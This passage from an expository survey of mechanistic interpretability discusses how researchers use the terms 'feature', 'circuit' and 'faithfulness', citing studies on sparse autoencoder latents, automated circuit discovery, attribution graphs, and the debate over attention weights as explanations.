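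These claims need different evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that a trained sparse autoencoder shows that one set of vectors can reconstruct the model's activations using only a few at a time, but not that it is the only such set. A label such as "negation" can correctly predict when a latent activates even if the latent doesn't affect the model's output. In their example, a researcher can use a "deception feature" to predict and steer a model's behaviour without knowing whether the model really represents deception or the feature is a useful fiction. They think many papers claim that the model really represents a feature but show only that the feature is useful.

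The latents a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations for ordinary web text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations had one. If a feature is defined as whatever the autoencoder finds, then changing the autoencoder's training text can give a model a refusal feature even though the model itself stays the same.

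### The coffee latent

Language models label most dictionary latents, because a single dictionary can have thousands or millions of them. The labelling model reads passages that activated a latent and describes what they have in common. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested some of these labels on Llama 3.1 8B, using published sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer.

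A latent in layer 18 matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on "coffee", "espresso" and their German and Japanese equivalents. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it activated on the token "coff", which also occurs in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued by writing about a coffin. When they suppressed the latent, the model avoided the word and used alternatives such as "casket". A latent labelled as being about Morocco also activated on other words containing "mor", and one labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on a photographer's exposure settings.

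The latent in layer 29 seems to track a string of letters, and it affects whether the model writes that string. Someone who read passages that were mostly about coffee could easily mislabel it as a coffee latent. An engineer who relied on that label and suppressed the latent to stop a model from discussing coffee would also change how it writes about funerals. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study shows that such errors occur but not how common they are.

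### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If training recovers the model's own units, the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and about 32,000 latents each. They paired the latents across the two autoencoders to maximize overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each latent has one vector for reading the activation and another for reconstructing it, and they called a latent shared if both vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner.

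The dictionaries trained with two different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in just one dictionary. On the larger model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other dictionary activated on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

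Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, were more optimistic. They also paired the latents of two dictionaries, but reported the average similarity of the pairs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the vectors that the two dictionaries use for reconstruction, n is the number of latents in each, and M is a way of pairing them. With about 16,000 latents on Pythia 160M, the best design reached 0.80. Consistency depended on how often a latent was active. The average similarity was 0.514 for the rarest group (active at most 2.4 times per million tokens) and 0.964 for the most frequent. When a language model compared the descriptions of paired latents on a scale from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs averaged 8.28 and the least similar 1.71.

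The figures of 30% and 0.80 are compatible, because 30% is the share of latents that pass a threshold and 0.80 is an average over all latents, including poor matches. The models and dictionary sizes also differed, and Song and colleagues selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. The papers disagree about the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input. Song and colleagues found it among the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than an older design.

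Dictionaries can differ even when the data contains true features to find. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained sparse autoencoders with 160 latents on it. The dictionaries matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as features, several latents could match the same true feature well, and different runs produced different ones.

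In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents fail to reappear. For each latent in one autoencoder's dictionary, they measured the share of the other dictionaries that contained a vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%, but most latents reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable latents were active less often, and their automatically generated descriptions more often involved word fragments or punctuation. Removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even after adjusting for how often they were active.

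The individual unstable latents did not reappear, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often describe one region with different axes, much as two maps of a town can use grids at different angles. By their measure of effective dimension, though, the region takes up around 60% of the space, so we would expect some overlap between runs by chance. If their interpretation is correct, part of the problem is that researchers are looking for individual directions when the reproducible object has several dimensions.

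### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that a single direction is too narrow a definition. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order. We can describe an idealised version with two coordinates for day k, counting from 0 to 6:

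$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

On this circle, "two days later" is always the same rotation of about 103 degrees, even from Saturday to Monday, whereas a straight line would need a special rule for the end of the week.

Any two-dimensional activation has two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when a feature is more than two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the coordinates, it either splits into statistically independent parts or is a mixture of parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent in this way, and breeds of dog might form such a mixture if each breed has its own direction. The circle of weekdays comes much closer to being irreducible, since one coordinate gives a lot of information about the other and both are usually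 needed. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them for calendar arithmetic.

The paper's title caused some confusion about the word "linear". The circle lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of activation space, so it is linear in that sense. Engels and colleagues reject only the assumption that every feature has one dimension. Sharkey and colleagues also treat that assumption as refuted, and note that the wider hypothesis that models represent concepts linearly has weaker and stronger versions.

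A sparse autoencoder is badly suited to representing a circle with two latents, because both would have to be active for almost every day, which its training discourages. Engels and colleagues expected it to use many latents with similar vectors instead, and they found the circles by grouping such latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a comparison with neuroscience, where many cells can each cover a small part of a continuous range. If language models work the same way, a group of latents would cover a curved structure like tiles, and someone who read the labels one by one could miss the structure.

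In an October 2026 reply, *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim question whether the weekday circle is continuous. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. In an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model represents anything between the days. Engels and colleagues had reported that early times of day shift the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved the activation by a similar amount. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas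 moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little in between.

These results do not challenge the finding that the days are arranged in a plane, but they weaken the claim that the circle is a single continuous variable. If the days are seven separate states, they might be more like the breeds of dog than the circle suggests. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations, so the shape alone does not show that the model works with one two-dimensional feature.

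### Proposed repairs

Many researchers now call the units of a sparse autoencoder "latents". Sharkey and colleagues explain that they do so because "feature" refers to several different ideas. With separate words, researchers can say that a latent matches no feature, or that one feature is spread over several latents. These statements make no sense if "feature" means the latent itself.

The change is incomplete, and Gerasimov and colleagues and Ronge and colleagues still call the units features. "Latent" also has an established meaning in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden causes of data. There, the latent factors are the real variables that generated the observations. A reader from that field could take "latent" to imply that the units are such variables, which mechanistic researchers wanted to avoid claiming. The new word also leaves "feature" undefined.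 Sharkey and colleagues think a satisfying formal definition is still missing, though they add that confused concepts can be useful in practice.

Joshi and colleagues list four things that "feature" can refer to in mechanistic papers: an individual neuron, a linear direction, an element of a learned dictionary, or a component of a circuit. All four are parts of the model's internals that researchers can intervene on. Joshi and colleagues themselves define a feature as any subspace of a model's representations, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. This covers both v and the plane of the weekdays. It also covers a line chosen at random, because they treat whether a feature means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

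Barez and colleagues build that evidence into the definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the presence or expression of a concept, and a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that we can identify in different contexts. A concept need not have a natural description in human language, although elsewhere they restrict features to concepts that humans can interpret. Ronge and colleagues adopt a similar two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben.

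To apply the definition of Barez and colleagues to v, a researcher would first check that sentences with a negation have high values on v and other sentences have low ones. The next step is to remove the direction from the activation:

$$(2, 1) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new activation has zero projection on v. If the probability of a positive review falls from 0.7 to 0.2, and comparable changes in other directions do not have this effect, there is a good case for calling v a negation feature of this model. If the probability stays at 0.7, v meets only the first half of the definition.

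By the same standard, the latent in layer 29 does not count as a feature for coffee, since it also activates on coffins, but it could count as a feature for the letters "coff". A feature can also have several dimensions under this definition. The definition does not settle the disagreement between seeds, because latents from two different dictionaries could both predict the same concept and affect the output. Barez and colleagues accept this, and give the example of a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests but may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal. Under their definition, researchers can establish that the direction is a feature for refusal without showing that it is the only one.

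## "Circuit": connected features, or the smallest part that does the task

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of parts inside a neural network and the connections between them. In the original use, from 2020, the parts are features that researchers already understand, and the circuit shows how the network builds one feature from others. In a use that spread after 2022, the parts are components such as attention heads, and they form a circuit if the model can still do a particular task when little else is intact. Researchers may not yet understand any of the parts in this second kind of circuit.

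### Circuits in computer science and neuroscience

A computer scientist is likely to take "circuit" to mean a Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as AND, OR and NOT that take zeros and ones as input and output a zero or a one. A threshold gate, which *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025) describes as a binary neuron, outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve if their depth stays constant as n grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

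Theorists use this class to bound what transformers can compute, because a transformer also has a fixed number of layers. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) cites proofs that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can simulate any transformer whose activations use a number of bits proportional to log n. On standard assumptions, such a transformer therefore cannot directly work out whether two points in an arbitrary graph are connected, though *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that this limit applies only if the model doesn't write out intermediate steps. These results hold for every transformer of this kind, however it was trained, so they do not identify which parts of a particular trained model do what.

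The mechanistic use is closer to the one in neuroscience, where a neural circuit is a group of connected brain cells that carries out a function. Olah and colleagues also borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology for a recurring pattern of connections.

### Automata and pruned networks

Researchers were recovering algorithms from neural networks long before anyone called the results circuits. They often extracted finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that move between them as they read symbols. Two states are enough to check whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, because each 1 can switch the state and each 0 can leave it unchanged. A recurrent network trained on this task can produce many different activation vectors, but if it has learned the rule, they should fall into groups that behave like the two states. In 1992 Giles and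 colleagues extracted automata by dividing a network's activation space into regions, treating the regions as states, and recording which region each symbol moved the network to. Omlin and Giles developed the approach further in 1996. Barez and colleagues count both papers as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability and think circuit discovery resembles this earlier work.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) introduced a method for extracting an automaton from any recurrent network. For networks that a small automaton can describe, the extracted automaton generally agreed with the network on over 99% of inputs. The automaton gives the whole algorithm but does not show which neurons carry it out. Circuit discovery usually finds the components first and leaves researchers to work out the algorithm.

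Pruning also looks for a small working part of a network, by removing weights or components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace it back to 1989 and note that it is usually used to make networks smaller and faster. Researchers writing in 1992 hoped that pruning would also make networks easier to interpret, but progress on this has been limited. In NLP, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) ranked attention heads by importance so that they could remove the least important ones, and Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for subnetworks from which a probe could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted both techniques to find circuits, changing little more than the objective and what replaces the removed parts.

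### From features and weights to products of matrices

Olah and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. One example is the curve circuit, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt by hand in *Curve Circuits*. Its features are curve detectors, some simpler and some more complex, and the pattern of weights between them rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

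Another circuit spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues called this motif "unioning over cases". Both circuits describe how the network computes one feature from others, and neither is specific to a particular task.

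Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, also used the word for products of weight matrices within a single attention head. In a model with one layer of attention and no feed-forward layers, these products are

$$W_E^{T}\,W_{QK}\,W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U\,W_{OV}\,W_E$$

where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into scores for the next token. Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first, the query-key (QK) circuit, gives how strongly one token attends to another. The second, the output-value (OV) circuit, gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

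Suppose a head makes "in" attend to an earlier "keep", which raises the score of "mind" as the next token. If "at" also attends to "keep" through this head, the head raises the score of "mind" after "at" too, because the OV circuit's output depends only on the attended token. We can predict this mistake from the weights without running the model. Every attention head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit, whether or not it does anything useful.

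### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. The paper notes that this is coarser than the 2020 definition, because the nodes are model components such as attention heads instead of meaningful directions.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher score (logit) than the other name in 99.3% of cases. They measured its performance by the difference between the two scores, which averaged 3.56.

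To isolate a circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Those sentences keep the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice. They found the relevant heads by working backwards from the output, and arranged them into a procedure:

1. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before, and where. Induction heads send a similar signal with the help of previous token heads.
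2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes. They found another group, the backup name mover heads, when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the job. With eight of these backups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

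Wang and colleagues wanted to know more than whether the circuit could do the task by itself. A model might contain two separate circuits, either of which is sufficient, and a researcher who found one of them would miss the other. Their completeness test therefore removes the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the resulting logit differences F:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

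This difference should be small for every K. If C is only one of two sufficient circuits and K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still does the task, so the difference is large. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst cases found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, close to the full model's score of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets with the largest differences mixed heads from several groups in ways that were hard to interpret.

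The minimality test checks that every component v is needed. For each one there must be some set K such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

A backup head passes because it matters once K includes the name movers. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference.

A circuit can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest one that can do the task. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did the task about as well, but it failed the completeness test even on random sets. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as "a minimal subgraph" that executes a specific task, which would favour the smaller one. The backup heads belong in the circuit if we want to know how the model responds to damage,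 but we can leave them out if we only want to know what normally produces the answer.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that repeating both names would confuse the model, because it finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also left the feed-forward layers in place throughout and did not explain what those layers contribute, although removing all but the first makes the model fail at the task.

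### Automated discovery

Finding such a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which removes connections (edges) between components. Because the residual stream is a sum, ACDC can change one earlier head's contribution to a later head's input without changing the rest of that input.

1. The researcher chooses prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ.
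2. ACDC starts at the output and considers each edge leading into it. It replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from a corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently.
4. It moves back to earlier components and repeats the process until it has tested every remaining edge.

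With τ = 0.05, for example, ACDC would delete an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.12, but keep one whose removal raises it to 0.20.

One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable in other tests. The results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts, the threshold and the measure of performance, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers, which are heads that work against the right answer, because removing them can improve the score. Conmy and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, because they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

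ACDC returns a diagram of components without an explanation of what they do. Conmy and colleagues leave that explanation for a later step, whereas under the 2020 definition researchers had to understand the features before they could call something a circuit.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, returned to circuits made of features, but took the features from a second network, a cross-layer transcoder trained to imitate a language model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation with few active features. Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of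 test prompts, after the researchers excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident.

That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model for each prompt. They added error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder and the original, and fixed the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. The output now matches exactly, and features affect one another in a simple way. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

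$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of s and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. The complete graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.

One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter, which activate a feature for writing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method does not explain because attention is held fixed.

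An attribution graph describes how the replacement model computes its output. That output exactly matches the original model's because the error terms guarantee it, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way. The evidence has to come from interventions on the original model. When researchers changed the original's activations along a feature's direction, the effects on other features and on the output generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

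The graph also covers only one prompt. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish circuits for a capability, such as identifying indirect objects, from circuits for a single query. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), published at the NLP workshop BlackboxNLP, is a software library for finding single-query feature circuits in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Use of "circuit" | Parts | What makes them a circuit |
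|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Logic or threshold gates | They compute a function on inputs of a given length |
| Image networks, 2020 | Features and the weights between them | The weights show how some features produce others |
| Attention heads, 2021 | Products of weight matrices | The design of the transformer |
| Indirect objects, 2022, and ACDC, 2023 | Model components and their connections | The behaviour survives when the rest is ablated |
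| Attribution graphs, 2025 | Features of a replacement model | They account for most of the influence on one output |

### Subnetworks that the model may not use

Showing that part of a network can do a task does not show that the whole network does it that way. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched for subnetworks in image classifiers with random weights, without training the weights. They gave every weight a score, kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and adjusted the scores until the remaining subnetwork classified images well. A subnetwork with 30% of the weights of one large random network reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained network of similar size. The complete random network could not classify images at all. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*,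 Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks that translated text with 98% and 92% of the performance of trained transformers on two benchmarks, although the subnetworks used trained token vectors.

In these experiments, the search for a subnetwork created the ability. Circuit researchers study models that can already do the task, and usually choose among heads or edges instead of individual weights. This gives the search less freedom, but it could still create the ability. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on reset networks. All the methods did much better on the trained network, but the two adapted from pruning could also improve their scores on the reset one, especially when they set removed components to zero. Conmy and colleagues took this to suggest that those two methods are more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

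Many circuits in the same trained network can fit the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else, and 85 circuits had perfect accuracy. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

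Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. An algorithm can compute XOR, for example, by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two acceptable combinations. They found 159 ways to map two candidate algorithms onto the network. Each mapping passed a causal test, in which changing an intermediate value in the network had the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. Since both algorithms passed, the test could not determine which one the network used.

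The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, so large models that must do many things may allow fewer alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may be different, but think that anyone who says the problem of multiple interpretations disappears at scale should demonstrate it.

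For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures how different two circuits are by the number of edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$\frac{|E(C_1) \cap E(C_2)|}{|E(C_1) \cup E(C_2)|}$$

Two circuits with 100 edges each and 20 in common have an overlap of 20/180, or about 0.11. When two circuits overlap this little and both preserve the model's performance, the paper calls the non-uniqueness "strong".

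### Interventions, new inputs and multiple descriptions

One reply is to test circuits by intervening in the full model, as completeness tests and the experiments that check attribution graphs do. These tests can rule out a subnetwork that does the task in isolation but has no effect on the model's answer. They may still leave several candidates, since the 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed a test of this kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest the stricter requirement that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

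Another reply is to test the circuit on inputs that were not used to find it. Conmy and colleagues did this for their induction circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made the test harder by finding circuits on one variant of a task, such as the indirect-object task, and testing them on another. The circuits carried over in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. The paper argues that the model uses different mechanisms for sentences that researchers had grouped as one task, though such a failure could also mean that the circuit was wrong.

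Another way to test a circuit is to ablate it and measure performance on unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of whole components were consistent from one example to the next. But ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but inconsistent between examples. A large drop in performance after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains a particular task, unless researchers also show that the model can still do other tasks.

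The remaining reply is that having several valid circuits may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. If the goal is to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough.

A model sometimes uses several circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has parallel pathways that write the same answer, and that small networks trained on modular addition can run several imperfect copies of an algorithm together. Two circuits that work side by side are both part of the correct explanation, unlike two incompatible accounts of the same neurons. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour can't do it by disabling one circuit if another can produce the same output.

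## "Faithfulness": true to the model's reasoning, or able to reproduce its output

In NLP, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Circuit researchers call a circuit faithful if the model still gives nearly the same output when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Since 2023, many researchers have also applied the word to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They call that reasoning faithful if it mentions what determined the answer. An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another.

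### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, explained by three earlier convictions. The explanation is plausible, since judges consider earlier convictions too. But if the model based its prediction on the defendant's postcode, the judge is relying on a reason that played no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome in such a case. They found that many researchers did not clearly separate the two, and gave the paper that introduced SHAP as an example.

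An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the classifier more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of usefulness as a separate quality called utility. In the husky experiment, the students' better judgement of the classifier was evidence of LIME's utility. The evidence that LIME was faithful is that it highlighted the snow, which its inventors had built the classifier to detect.

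Nor can people tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who knew enough about the model to judge would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely instead on one or more of three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If the explanation is itself a model, such as a decision tree, it is then unfaithful when its predictions differ from those of the model it explains.
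- A model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay much the same when a small change to the input leaves the prediction unchanged.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A list of scores, one for each word, can then be a faithful explanation.

All three can fail. Two networks can compute XOR with different algorithms, so they make the same predictions without reasoning in the same way. In "The film was not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is there, so the two words' contributions aren't independent.

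Because the assumptions almost never hold exactly, researchers could declare nearly any method unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so it will always fail to match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg instead called for measures of how faithful a method is. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of review but not others. They left it to other researchers to work out how to measure this.

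### Erasing the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such measures for explanations that highlight words. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class j for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.30 when we delete the highlighted words, and to 0.75 when we delete everything else. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but, despite the name, low sufficiency.

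ERASER is a collection of seven datasets with human markings of the passages that support the correct answer, so it can also measure plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words, including LIME and the classifier's own attention weights. To measure comprehensiveness, they deleted the highest-scoring words, in amounts from 1% to 50% of the text, and averaged the results. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human markings on five of them. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, and LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187, so someone who chose the method with the more sensible-looking highlights would have chosen the less faithful one by this measure.

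The measure has two weaknesses. If a review calls the film terrible twice and the explanation highlights only one instance, deleting the highlighted words may barely change the classifier's output, even though the classifier used them. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences that may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and this could cause part of the drop from 0.90 to 0.30.

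To avoid the problem, some models select a passage and then classify the text from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these explanations as faithful by construction, because the classifier sees nothing else. But this covers only the classification step. The selector reads the whole text, and might recognise that a review is negative, for example, before picking a passage to match. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

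### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness in NLP concerned attention weights. By 2019 many papers presented these weights as explanations. If a classifier gave most of its weight to "waste" in a negative film review, readers would conclude that "waste" was the reason for the verdict. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea, mainly on recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, produce a vector $h_t$ for each word, and base their output on a weighted sum of the vectors:

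$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The attention weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the agreement was probably weak because, in a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" also carries information about the words around it, so a large weight on that vector is not necessarily a large weight on that word.

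Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to give different predictions. For one negative review, they constructed weights that favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the word responsible for the prediction would be misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, whereas a real network computes them with a component trained together with the rest. They therefore trained complete networks to make nearly the same predictions as the original networks with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the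 weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had constructed.

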